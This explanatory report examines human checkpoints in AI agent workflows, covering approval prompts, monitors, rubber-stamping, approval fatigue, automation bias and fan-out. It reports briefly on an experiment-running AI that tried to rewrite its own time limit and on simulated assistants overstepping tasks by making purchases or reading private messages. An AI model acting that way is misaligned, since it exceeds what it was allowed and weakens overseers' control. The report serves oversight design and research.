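# Designing human roles in AI agent workflows so that oversight stays meaningful

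## Human checkpoints in AI agent workflows and what makes them meaningful

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate activity in which an organization assigns people to monitor an AI system and intervene when professional judgment, set criteria or the law calls for it, to make harm rarer and less severe. Researchers studied similar work in aviation and nuclear power for decades before anyone applied the term to AI. The EU's AI Act now requires human oversight for high-risk systems.

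AI agents carry out long chains of steps on their own, which makes them harder to oversee. Organizations often keep a person in the chain to approve, change or stop what the agent does. Whether that person makes any difference depends largely on how the organization designs the job.

### Agents and agentic workflows

An AI agent is software that pursues a goal over several steps and has some freedom to choose those steps. Most current agents are built around a large language model, the kind of model that also powers chatbots. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) from IMDA, Singapore's regulator for infocommunications and media, lists instructions, memory and tools as the other parts. Tools matter most here because they let the agent change things outside the conversation, for instance by editing a file, updating a customer database or making a payment.

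In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) describe a workflow in which a user states a goal in plain language, the model interprets it and breaks it into a plan, and an "action layer" uses tools to carry out the plan. Errors can enter when the model turns the goal into a plan, and again when the agent turns the plan into actions. Passi and Singh call the distance between what the user asked for and what the agent does the goal-plan-execution gap. A user who delegates to an agent hands over the task and much of the judgment about how to do it.

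An agentic workflow is a process in which AI agents plan and carry out several steps, using tools, with limited human direction. Anthropic's developer guide, *Building effective agents*, uses "workflow" only for systems that follow predefined code paths and "agent" only for systems in which the model directs its own process. According to IMDA, most business deployments mix the two, so the broader definition is more useful for questions about oversight.

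AI agents are hard for a person to oversee because they take so many steps. An older system that produced a risk score gave the overseer one output to check. An agent produces plans, tool calls and intermediate results faster than a person can review them, and an early mistake carries through to later steps. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, add that the overseer is often also the user, who wants the task finished while supervising how the agent does it.

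### A refund desk

In a hypothetical example, a retailer uses an agent to handle 1,000 refund claims a day. The agent takes five steps for each claim: it reads the claim, finds the order, decides what the retailer owes, pays, and writes to the customer. For simplicity, every claim leads to a proposed payment, and 1% of these proposals are wrong. The agent may have found the wrong order, miscalculated the amount, or accepted a claim that the retailer's rules exclude.

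One reviewer must approve every payment before the money is sent. Working eight hours without breaks, the reviewer has about 29 seconds per claim. Ten payments a day are wrong, or one every 48 minutes on average, and nothing on the screen marks which ones.

### The forms a checkpoint takes

A checkpoint is a point in a workflow where a person can approve, change or stop what an agent does. That person is the reviewer, whatever their job title. Developers choose how many checkpoints to include and where to put them. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* treats autonomy as a design decision separate from capability. For example, developers can require even a very capable agent to consult its user before each action.

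The refund reviewer approves single actions. *Magentic-UI* (2025) describes a more selective approach for agents that work in a web browser. Developers label each type of action in advance. Actions that are always irreversible, such as uploading a file, need the user's approval. Those that are never irreversible, such as scrolling, run automatically. For anything in between, such as clicking a button, a second language model determines whether to ask the user. This spares the user many requests, but a model then partly determines which actions the user reviews.

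Approvals can also last for different lengths of time. In CodeBuddy, a Tencent coding agent that IMDA presents as a case study, permission to edit files expires at the end of the session, while permission to run a given command can be permanent for a project. One click then covers many later actions, unless CodeBuddy's monitoring flags one as suspicious and prompts the user again.

Plan approval puts the checkpoint before the agent acts. IMDA suggests that the reviewer edit a complex plan rather than only approve or reject it, since a yes or no gives the agent little to work with. One approval covers many steps, which saves time. The reviewer can check whether the plan fits the goal, but can't yet check whether the agent follows the plan. Agents revise their plans when they run into errors, so an agent may depart from even a sound plan after it is approved.

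Another option is to let the agent run while a person watches and can interrupt. Magentic-UI combines this with other checkpoints. According to *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), its users first help shape the plan, then follow a running list of actions, each with a screenshot, and receive a summary at the end. Passi and Singh doubt that the power to interrupt is worth much by itself, because a pause button only helps a user who can tell what the agent has done and when to press it.

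Review of finished work is the most familiar kind of checkpoint. In a talk summarized in *Challenges of Human Oversight*, by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, the legal scholar Anne Lauber-Rönsberg notes that a reviewer may check every output, only a sample, or only those for which an affected person requests a review. But a result may not show how the agent reached it. Passi and Singh describe a 2024 case in which the company Sakana AI tested a system that runs scientific experiments. When some experiments exceeded their time limit, the system tried to rewrite the code to extend the limit rather than make the experiments faster, as it should have. Someone who checked only the final results could easily have missed this.

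People can set limits before the agent starts. They can deny it access to certain data, or require approval only for payments above some amount. IMDA advises organizations to build such limits into the tools, especially for riskier actions, because written instructions to the model are less reliable. For example, an agent with read-only access to a database cannot change the data even if it misinterprets its task.

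### In the loop and on the loop

People use the phrase "human in the loop" for nearly all of these arrangements. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) propose sorting them by the person's causal role. They define a person as in the loop, or a "gate", if the process cannot produce an output without that person's contribution. A person is on the loop, or a "switch", if the process produces outputs by default and the person can prevent, change or override them from outside.

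A small change in the software can turn a gate into a switch. The reviewer at the refund desk is a gate because no payment goes out without approval. If the retailer changes the rule so that each payment goes out after ten minutes unless the reviewer stops it, the reviewer becomes a switch, even though the person, the screen and the claims are the same. When the reviewer does nothing under the original rule, the queue grows and somebody will soon complain, whereas under the new rule ten wrong payments go out every day and perhaps nobody notices.

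A person's position also depends on the process in question. The refund reviewer is in the loop for payments, but the agent reads claims and looks up orders on its own.

Baum and Laux distinguish three timings of oversight for people on the loop. Synchronous oversight happens during the process, while the person can still intervene before an output takes effect. The length of the delay doesn't matter, so reviewing a batch of payments held until evening still counts. Asynchronous oversight happens afterwards, through logs or audits, and can only improve later decisions. Anticipatory oversight happens beforehand, when a person sets the bounds within which the agent will act, and revises them from experience. Baum and Laux expect anticipatory oversight to remain workable where agents act too fast, and on too large a scale, for anyone to correct individual decisions.

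| Form of checkpoint | At the refund desk | Position and timing |
|---|---|---|
| Approving single actions | The reviewer approves each payment | In the loop |
| Approving a plan | The reviewer approves the agent's plan for a complicated claim before the agent acts on it | In the loop, for the plan |
| Watching and interrupting | Payments go out unless the reviewer stops them | On the loop, during |
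| Reviewing finished work | The reviewer checks a sample of last week's payments and has the agent's instructions corrected | On the loop, after |
| Setting limits beforehand | The retailer caps the refunds that the agent may propose, and adjusts the cap over time | On the loop, before |

Baum and Laux dispute that a gate is the safer arrangement just because nothing happens without a human. They reserve the term "human oversight" for people on the loop who have the preparation and the means to intervene, and they argue that someone who must click "approve" on every decision, and does so without judging, is not an overseer. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) write in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* that a gate people pass routinely "supplies no oversight at all".

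The definition is stricter than everyday usage, and a gatekeeper who judges each case well still reduces risk. Baum and Laux accept that one person can be both gatekeeper and overseer, but they worry that a person who helps run a process tends to lose critical distance from it. They suggest adding a second, independent overseer who looks at patterns across many decisions.

A checkpoint is a rubber stamp if its outcome would be the same had the reviewer not looked. A single approval can't show whether this is the case. If an agent proposes 1,000 refunds and ten are wrong, a careful reviewer and a careless one will both approve the 990 correct refunds and differ only on the other ten.

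### Four conditions for effective oversight

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) starts from the premise that oversight exists to reduce risk. A person can reliably avert a risk only if some available action would avert it, and if the person knows this, can carry out the action, and wants to. An effective overseer therefore needs causal power, epistemic access (sufficient knowledge of the situation), self-control and fitting intentions. On a common philosophical account, the first three together amount to moral responsibility, so an effective overseer is a morally responsible person with the right intentions.

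Sterz and colleagues make a conceptual argument, which they did not test in an experiment. They also do not specify how much power or knowledge is "sufficient", because a factory robot and a university admissions tool call for different amounts. The argument is still useful for design. Each condition is necessary, so a checkpoint that lacks one becomes a rubber stamp, however well it meets the other three.

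Causal power is the ability to make a real difference to the system or its effects. Sterz and colleagues warn of "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work or a workplace that ignores the overseer's objections by default. At the refund desk, the "reject" button might only add a note to the file while the payment goes out anyway. Or a rejected claim might return to the agent, which proposes the same payment again until the reviewer gives in. Lacking a real choice may also affect how people see their role. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment involving a drone crash in which participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and less causally connected to the crash, than participants who had one. These findings concern perceptions, so they do not show that such people oversee worse, though the feeling seems unlikely to make them more watchful.

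Epistemic access is easy to lose in a workflow with several steps. If the agent picks the wrong order in step two, everything after that will match the wrong order, including the amount and the product named in the letter. A reviewer who sees only a name, an amount and a one-line justification has no reason to suspect a mistake. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three forms of the problem: the relevant information may be missing from the screen, the reviewer may not notice it, or the reviewer may notice it but misread it.

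IMDA recommends short approval requests instead of long logs, with the risk or a confidence score attached. That is sensible for a reviewer with 29 seconds, but if the agent writes the request, it will probably repeat the agent's mistake. The reviewer needs a source of facts independent of the agent, in this case the customer's order history, and enough time to check it.

Sterz and colleagues use "self-control" to mean the ability to choose any available course of action and follow it through, which includes control over one's own attention. Their example is someone who oversees a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job so uneventful that a normal person's mind cannot help wandering. The refund reviewer is busier but has a similar problem, with 1,000 nearly identical requests a day, 990 of which should be approved. Mitchell and colleagues call it "approval fatigue" when people stop paying close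 attention to what they approve. On this account, even a conscientious reviewer may fail, because the repetition wears down the attention that the job requires.

A reviewer may be able to catch an error but not want to. Few reviewers intend harm, and the more likely cause is a conflict of interest that the employer has created. A bonus for clearing the queue encourages quick approval. So does requiring a written report for every rejection but only a click for an approval, and Sterz and colleagues expect some people to let bad outputs pass under such a rule. For high-risk actions, IMDA asks for a written justification whether the reviewer approves or rejects, which at least removes this incentive to approve. A reviewer's other responsibilities can also create a conflict. If a refund reviewer is also responsible for how fast customers get their money, each rejection counts against them.

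A checkpoint can meet the conditions for some cases and fail them for others. Suppose a proper check of one refund claim, including the order history, takes three minutes, so the reviewer can do 160 in eight hours. If the reviewer picks those claims at random and clicks through the rest, the checks will cover 1.6 of the ten wrong payments on an average day. The other 840 claims go unread, though the retailer's records show a human approval for each one.

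## Approval habits, rare errors and the limits of attention

Most of the evidence on how people behave at agent checkpoints comes from software developers, who adopted agents early and whose tools often stop to request permission. Developers are a favorable case for oversight because they tend to know the technology well and can test what an agent produces before anyone relies on it.

### What developers approve

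Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked its user by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of these permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* gives a newer figure of 97%. Both percentages are shares of prompts, so a user who answers a hundred counts as much as twenty users who answer five each. Sessions with the prompts switched off aren't counted. The higher figure may mean that users have become less careful, but the approval rate would also rise if the agent made fewer mistakes.

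Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and that the share rises to over 40% by 750 sessions. More experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in around 9% of turns (the stretches of work between the agent starting and stopping), compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions.

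Anthropic interprets the two trends as a change of strategy. New users approve each action beforehand, so they have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. In Baum and Laux's terms, users change from gates to switches as they gain experience.

That is plausible, but the interruption figures are weak evidence of good oversight. Anthropic had Claude classify the reasons for interruptions. In 32% of them, the user was supplying missing technical context or corrections; in 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much; and in 7%, the user already had enough help to go on alone. The most experienced users are also unusual. The data cover only people who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by publication in February was opening about five a day. Anthropic adds that these users may be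 attempting harder tasks, which need more human input. Nobody counted the turns that users should have interrupted but didn't.

Users of other products have similar habits. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a "sizable minority" of people using the coding agent Codex inside OpenAI had set a standing rule that allowed every command beginning with "python". Because a Python script can do almost anything, the rule comes close to removing the checkpoint.

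*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of problems between agents and users' files. The user's review played a part in 105 of them. In 80, the user had set the agent to run without asking for approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt gave the user too little information. Because the sample includes only reported problems, it does not show how often automatic approval causes problems.

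*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, cautions that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or the need to keep moving rather than trust. A tool that learns from past choices could therefore turn a tired user's clicks into a permanent permission.

### What developers check instead

Developers who click through prompts are often careful elsewhere. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025 for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. Most of the oversight these developers described came before or after the agent's work. They wrote standing instructions, drafted plans with the agent, broke tasks into small pieces and reviewed the finished code. They rarely watched the agent while it ran, and most never sought out its reasoning.

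Reviewers found the code hard to check because they had not written it, and they had to review it again each time the agent fixed something. So they took shortcuts. Several assumed the agent had followed its plan, and checked the plan instead of the code. "I just look at the plan," one said. Others accepted code that passed its tests, skimmed the agent's summary of its changes, or trusted the agent when it used a programming language they didn't know.

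Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations to more work than anyone could fully check. Each shortcut still depends on an assumption. Reading the plan works if the agent follows it, and reading test results works if the tests cover what matters. The interviews don't measure how often these assumptions fail. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at the same company, Microsoft, and they gave their agents fairly small tasks, which made it less risky to skip monitoring.

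A larger survey found the same split between code and actions. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026 about seven types of agent action, and 64% often approved at least one type without close review. For individual types, the share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for connecting to the internet or outside tools. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

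Careful code review can't make up for this, since an agent can delete a database or send a password to a stranger and still deliver a flawless program.

Among developers who had heard of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how long and how often people had used agents. Hearing about incidents is unlikely to make people careless, so some other difference between the groups probably explains the gap. The answers are self-reports from volunteers, but they give little support to the idea that warning reviewers about the dangers will be enough.

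Approval prompts are part of the problem. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that most approval prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line, the least informative presentation. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* gives the example of a request to run "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but permits whatever the script contains. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who habitually inspected "diffs", line-by-line displays of what changed in a file, less often approved actions without scrutiny in four of the seven categories, including destructive commands. These developers may be more careful people, or having something concrete to read may help.

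### Why a high approval rate proves little

Even an approval rate of 93% or 97% can't by itself establish that reviewers are rubber-stamping. Signal detection theory, developed in the 1950s partly to describe radar operators, explains why.

A reviewer checking payments for errors can get four results. Stopping a wrong payment is a hit, and approving one is a miss. Stopping a good payment is a false alarm, and the fourth result is approving a good payment. The hit rate is the share of wrong payments the reviewer stops, and the false alarm rate is the share of good payments the reviewer stops.

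At the refund desk, the agent proposes 1,000 payments a day and ten are wrong. Suppose an attentive reviewer catches 90% of the wrong payments and also stops 5% of the good ones. An inattentive reviewer catches 30% and stops 1%. On an average day they would do this:

| Reviewer | Wrong payments stopped, of 10 | Good payments stopped, of 990 | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive | 9 | 49.5 | 94.2% |
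| Inattentive | 3 | 9.9 | 98.7% |
| Perfect | 10 | 0 | 99% |
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 100% |

The inattentive reviewer's approval rate is much closer to a perfect reviewer's. A manager who looks only at rejections would also be misled, because 15% of the payments the attentive reviewer stops are wrong, compared with 23% for the inattentive reviewer. The attentive reviewer seems fussy by that measure and bothers 50 honest customers a day, but lets only one wrong payment through, compared with seven for the inattentive reviewer.

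Signal detection theory separates two problems a reviewer can have, a badly set threshold and poor sensitivity. Wrong claims usually look more suspicious than good ones, but the two groups overlap. The reviewer stops every claim that looks more suspicious than some threshold. Lowering the threshold stops more wrong claims (hits) but also more good ones (false alarms). Sensitivity is the ability to tell wrong claims from good ones, and only better sensitivity can raise hits without also raising false alarms.

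The usual measure of sensitivity is d′ (pronounced "d prime"), the distance between the averages of the two groups in standard deviations:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. For the attentive reviewer, d′ is 1.28 + 1.64, or about 2.9. For the inattentive reviewer, it is −0.52 + 2.33, or about 1.8. The inattentive reviewer therefore has a higher threshold for stopping a payment and is also worse at telling bad payments from good ones. If the attentive reviewer only raised the threshold until they stopped 1% of good payments, their hit rate would still be about 73%. The remaining fall, from 73% to 30%, comes from checking less carefully.

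Applying this to real agents requires knowing which actions were wrong. An experiment in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) met this requirement. People from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions in a day of email, travel and shopping. Eleven actions were necessary for the tasks, and seven went beyond them, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

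One group of 34 people had to approve or deny every action. They approved 94.1% of the necessary actions, but also 40.3% (96 of 238) of the actions that overstepped. If denying an overstepping action counts as a hit, their hit rate was about 60% and their false alarm rate about 6%, which gives a d′ of roughly 1.8, the same as for the inattentive refund reviewer. Fatigue can hardly explain the wrong approvals, since the whole task took less than two and a half minutes.

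Some of these approvals may not have been mistakes. Of the 34 participants, 30 let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, a call nobody had asked for but many people would welcome. Only seven let it announce publicly that they were traveling. Yan distinguishes what the task authorized from what the person would like, and an approved action can go beyond the task and still be one the person would like.

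### When errors are rare

More than a third of the actions in Yan's experiment overstepped, but at most real checkpoints nearly every action is fine. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions in OpenAI's report on Codex, 720 would have required a user's approval. An automatic reviewer refused seven of those, or about 1%. The reviewer makes mistakes, so the true share of actions that should be refused is uncertain, but a human with the same judgment would have approved about 99%.

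Rare errors are harder to catch, even for people who are trying. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, had volunteers look for tools among overlapping pictures of other objects, a task like screening luggage by X-ray. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

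The volunteers may simply have got into a rhythm of pressing "no". Fleck and Mitroff (2007) tested this in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* by letting people take back their last answer, and most of the effect disappeared in their simple search task. Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) then used harder images, closer to real luggage, and gave the result in their title, *Even in correctable search, some types of rare targets are frequently missed*. So an undo button at the refund desk would help with slips of the finger, but not with claims that the reviewer had barely read.

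Experts also miss more when what they are looking for is rare. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe added 100 mammograms, half of them showing cancer, to the ordinary work of a screening clinic over nine months, so that cancers remained rare. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. When radiologists read the same set in a laboratory, where half the cases were cancers, they missed 12%.

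Much of the effect comes from a higher threshold, and signal detection theory implies that raising it is partly rational. Someone who wants to keep total costs down should stop a payment when the evidence is more than k times as likely from a wrong payment as from a good one, where

k = (good payments ÷ wrong payments) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)

If both mistakes are equally bad, k is 1 when half the payments are wrong, but 99 at the refund desk, where the reviewer should approve unless the evidence of an error is overwhelming. If a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, k at the refund desk falls to about 2, and moderate suspicion is enough to reject a refund. But the reviewer may weigh the two mistakes differently from the retailer, because a false alarm lengthens the queue today while a miss may never come to light. A reviewer can therefore act sensibly by their own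 priorities and still be nearly useless to the retailer.

The most direct evidence about agents comes from a test that Anthropic ran with Claude Code. Each of 1,053 paid testers met one dangerous command, disguised as a routine permission prompt, in the middle of a coding session. A known mistake planted to see whether the reviewer catches it is called a seeded error. The company Hyrax reports on its blog that 143 testers (13.6%) caught the command, a far lower rate than that of the volunteers who looked at luggage images. The test measures detection, which the approval figures do not. Users reject about 3% of prompts in general, and these testers rejected the dangerous one only four or five times as often. The two groups differ, so the comparison is rough, but here the high approval rate does seem to go with poor detection.

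Users respond differently to plans. Hyrax also cites production data from Anthropic in which users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes. This agrees with what developers told Dhanorkar and colleagues about where they put their effort. The figure suggests that people who click through small requests will still exercise judgment over a larger one, though it isn't a rate of errors caught, because a user may reject a plan just to refine it.

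Showing people fewer requests doesn't necessarily improve their judgment. In Yan's second group, a language model approved eight of the 18 actions and referred the other ten, including all seven that overstepped, to the participants. They still approved 46.1% of the overstepping actions, no better than the people who saw all 18. The two-minute session may have been too short for fatigue to build up or for participants to learn how common bad requests were. Or people who can't tell what an assistant should do may need something other than fewer requests.

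### Attention over time

Attention also falls during a long watch. The psychologist Norman Mackworth ran the classic experiment to find out why British radar operators missed submarines during the Second World War. In *The breakdown of vigilance during prolonged visual search* (1948), people watched a pointer move around a blank clock face, one step a second. At irregular intervals, 12 times in each half-hour, the pointer jumped a double step, and the observer had to press a key. Observers missed about 16% of the jumps in the first half-hour and about 26% in the second. After that, misses rose only slightly, to 28% by the end of two hours. The decline did not appear when people alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest.

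Later researchers asked whether the observers had lost sensitivity or raised their threshold for responding. Parasuraman (1979), in *Memory load and event rate control sensitivity decrements in sustained attention*, found that sensitivity fell when events came quickly and people had to compare each one with a standard held in memory. In other tasks, the decline in detections mostly reflected a growing reluctance to respond.

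A refund reviewer has to remember the retailer's rules but sees only about two claims a minute, which is slow for these experiments. The reviewer's threshold for flagging a claim therefore seems more likely to drift than their ability to recognize a bad one. This inference extends findings about watching pointers and flashes to reading documents, so it is too uncertain to quantify.

Watching for rare events is also tiring, even though the person seems to do nothing. Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews argued this in their 2008 review, *Vigilance Requires Hard Mental Work and Is Stressful*. Developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues reported something similar. Although 83% said that agents reduced their workload, 63% rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely demanding. Half of the sample said both.

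Anthropic's test with the planted command had a similar result. According to Hyrax, testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% once they had answered 50 or more prompts. Some of the drop may not be fatigue, because people who have answered 50 prompts may differ from those who have answered five, for instance by answering faster. The low starting rate is arguably a bigger problem than the drop, since a break every half-hour might bring a tired reviewer back to 17%, but five in six dangerous commands would still go through. Misplaced trust in the agent may explain some of those remaining misses.

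### One person and several agents

In the examples so far, each reviewer has had one agent or one queue, but heavy users now often run several agents at once. Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in agents, reported that 86.6% of users in its most engaged group had started a chat while another agent was still running, compared with 25.2% of users between the median and the top tenth.

Researchers who study robots have a formula for how many a person can handle. Olsen and Goodrich introduced the measure, called fan-out, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (2003). In its common form it is

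fan-out = (unattended time ÷ attention time) + 1

Unattended time is how long a robot can work acceptably before it needs the person again. Attention time is how long the person then spends on it. The "+ 1" is the robot the person is attending to while the others run.

Suppose the retailer gives its complicated claims to separate agents. Each works on a claim for 12 minutes and then needs a three-minute check. While one agent works, the reviewer can check four others, so the fan-out is 12 ÷ 3 + 1 = 5. Five agents would finish 20 claims an hour, and the reviewer would never be idle.

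This works only if the agents take turns. Real agents finish at irregular times, and when two need the reviewer at once, one has to wait. In a standard queueing model, where working and checking times vary randomly around the same averages, the five agents finish about 16 claims an hour, which is no more than four agents would finish if they never had to wait. On average, each agent waits nearly four minutes for a three-minute check. The reviewer is also idle some of the time, because all five agents happen to be working.

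Switching between claims also takes time. According to Mitchell and colleagues, a person judging an agent's request must have in mind the agent's goal, its plan, what it has already done and where it stands now. A reviewer who comes back after looking at four other claims has to rebuild all of that. If rebuilding takes one minute, attention time rises to four minutes and the fan-out falls to 4, not counting any queueing.

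In *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, Cummings and Mitchell (2008) modeled how many drones one operator could control. Their estimate fell by up to 67% when they included the time drones spent waiting for the operator. The largest share of this waiting time came from operators losing track of the situation and noticing too late that a drone needed them.

Nobody has established comparable figures for AI agents, but the formula shows how much depends on task length. In Anthropic's data on Claude Code, the median turn lasted around 45 seconds. If reading what the agent did takes another 45 seconds, the fan-out is 2. Longer turns give the supervisor more time for other agents but also more to review, so doubling the length of a task does not necessarily raise the number of agents one person can supervise.

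Fan-out also doesn't measure the quality of a reviewer's attention. A reviewer who glances at each complicated claim for ten seconds, instead of checking it for three minutes, has a fan-out of 73. A retailer that judged its reviewers by how many agents they could run would favor the ones who had stopped checking.

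## Automation complacency and automation bias

Even a well-rested reviewer with few cases to read can miss errors because the system is usually right. Researchers distinguish two ways this happens, automation complacency and automation bias.

Automation complacency means checking an automated system less than its error rate and the stakes warrant. At the refund desk, a complacent reviewer stops opening order histories because the last few hundred proposals were fine. Automation bias means following an automated recommendation instead of finding and weighing the evidence oneself. A reviewer with this bias might open the order history, see that the customer has already received a refund, and approve a second one because the agent recommended it.

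Complacency and bias overlap, since a reviewer who hasn't opened the order history has little to go on except the agent's recommendation. Getting reviewers to open the history helps with complacency but not with bias, because they may read it and still side with the agent.

### The attention account

*Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) explains both effects by where people direct their attention. Someone with several tasks can't attend fully to all of them, so they shift attention from the automated task, which seems to need it least, to the others. If the system then makes no error, or makes one that nobody notices, the person sees no harm from looking away and does so more readily next time. Noticing a failure weakens this habit.

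*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) quotes a regular user of AI tools who said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Passi and Singh argue that a highly reliable agent can therefore be harder to oversee than an unreliable one.

The classic evidence comes from *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993). Forty people used a simple flight simulator in four half-hour sessions. They steered with a joystick and managed the fuel by hand, while an automatic system monitored the gauges and corrected malfunctions. If the system missed a malfunction, the participant had to catch it.

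In *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) describe an experiment of this design with 24 people. Each ten-minute block contained 16 malfunctions. The system caught 14 of the 16 malfunctions in every block for a quarter of the participants, and nine for another quarter. For the remaining half, it switched between 14 and nine with each new block.

Participants whose system kept switching between levels of reliability were soon catching over 80% of the malfunctions it missed. Those whose system had constant reliability caught only about a third on average in the 1993 paper. The gap emerged after about 20 minutes. When watching the gauges was the only task, people caught the failures very efficiently, whether or not the system's reliability varied. This supports the attention account, because people could evidently see the failures when nothing else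 competed for their attention.

A system with a constant failure rate seems to have encouraged neglect even when that rate was high. Participants whose system always missed seven of 16 malfunctions did no better than those whose system always missed two. The experimenters had also told everyone to concentrate on steering and fuel, so some of the neglect came from following instructions. Managers do something similar when they give a reviewer other work because they assume the agent needs little supervision.

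No retailer would use a refund agent that failed as often as these systems did. Parasuraman and Bahri's group suggested that complacency could still do harm when automation is at least 99% reliable, as the refund agent is, but they did not test this.

### Following the machine against the evidence

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, distinguished two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the automated aid did not alert them to it. In a commission error, a person follows the aid's instruction despite contradicting information, which they may not have checked.

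Eighty students performed a simulated flight task with 100 events that required a response. Half of them had an aid that announced events and recommended actions. The aid handled 88 events correctly, failed to announce six, and gave wrong instructions for the other six. The experimenters told the students that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always right. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, reports the results below.

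| Type of event | Number | Correct responses with the aid | Correct responses without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The aid was right | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| The aid failed to announce the event | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| The aid gave a wrong instruction | 6 | 2.1 | about 6 |
| All events | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

(For events that the aid failed to announce, any response counted as correct. The "about 6" follows from the totals.)

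Students with the aid missed an average of 2.4 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.2 for students without it. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.9 of the six wrong instructions, although the gauges or map on the same screen showed that each was wrong.

Students thought the aid announced about 81% of events when it announced 94%, so overconfidence in the aid doesn't explain why they followed it. Telling reviewers an agent's true error rate may therefore change little. Students who gave higher estimates of wrong instructions did make fewer commission errors, but perhaps only because they checked the gauges and so noticed more of the wrong instructions.

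Students with the aid did better over all 100 events because it helped them with the routine ones. Students without it did better on the 12 events where the aid failed, which is the result emphasized in the published abstract. Whether the aid was worth having depends on how serious the consequences of a failure are.

Alberdi et al. (2009) caution that "complacency" often seems the natural explanation for such errors when they actually result from how people decide under uncertainty. A refund reviewer who can't tell whether a receipt is genuine may treat the absence of a fraud warning as evidence that the receipt is genuine. Telling the reviewer to pay more attention won't improve that judgment, because the case itself is hard.

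### Instructions, a second person and expertise

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick then tested whether instructions or a partner would reduce errors. In this second experiment, which the NASA report also describes, 48 students worked alone and 96 worked in pairs. Each again had six chances to make each kind of error.

Students told they could check the aid's instructions made 3.84 commission errors on average. Those told they *must* check made 3.31, which was not a statistically significant improvement. Adding "Verify" to every on-screen instruction had no effect either. A standing reminder to review an agent's work carefully is a similar measure.

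Explaining the two kinds of error, and how to avoid them, worked better. It cut commission errors to 2.59, about a third fewer than in the first group. Nothing in the experiment reduced omission errors.

Pairs made as many errors of both kinds as people working alone. Each partner may have relied on the other to keep watch. The second person also had 75 multiplication problems to work through, so checking was not their only task. Skitka reports that automation bias also persisted in a related simulator study with two-pilot crews.

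Expertise reduces automation bias but does not remove it. Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

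These figures compare good advice with bad advice and lack a no-advice baseline, so they overstate the harm of bad advice if good advice also helped. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulation with 223 healthcare professionals that included this baseline. Correct AI advice made an accurate decision far more likely, but wrong advice lowered accuracy significantly below the baseline.

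Other studies of professionals are more reassuring. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four that did not used domain experts on tasks that fitted their work. Five of the nine that did used paid online workers on tasks they had no stake in or knowledge of, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Such workers also earn more by finishing quickly. Some laboratory results may therefore overstate automation bias among professionals at work. The radiologists, however, were professionals doing a familiar task, although no patient depended on their answers.

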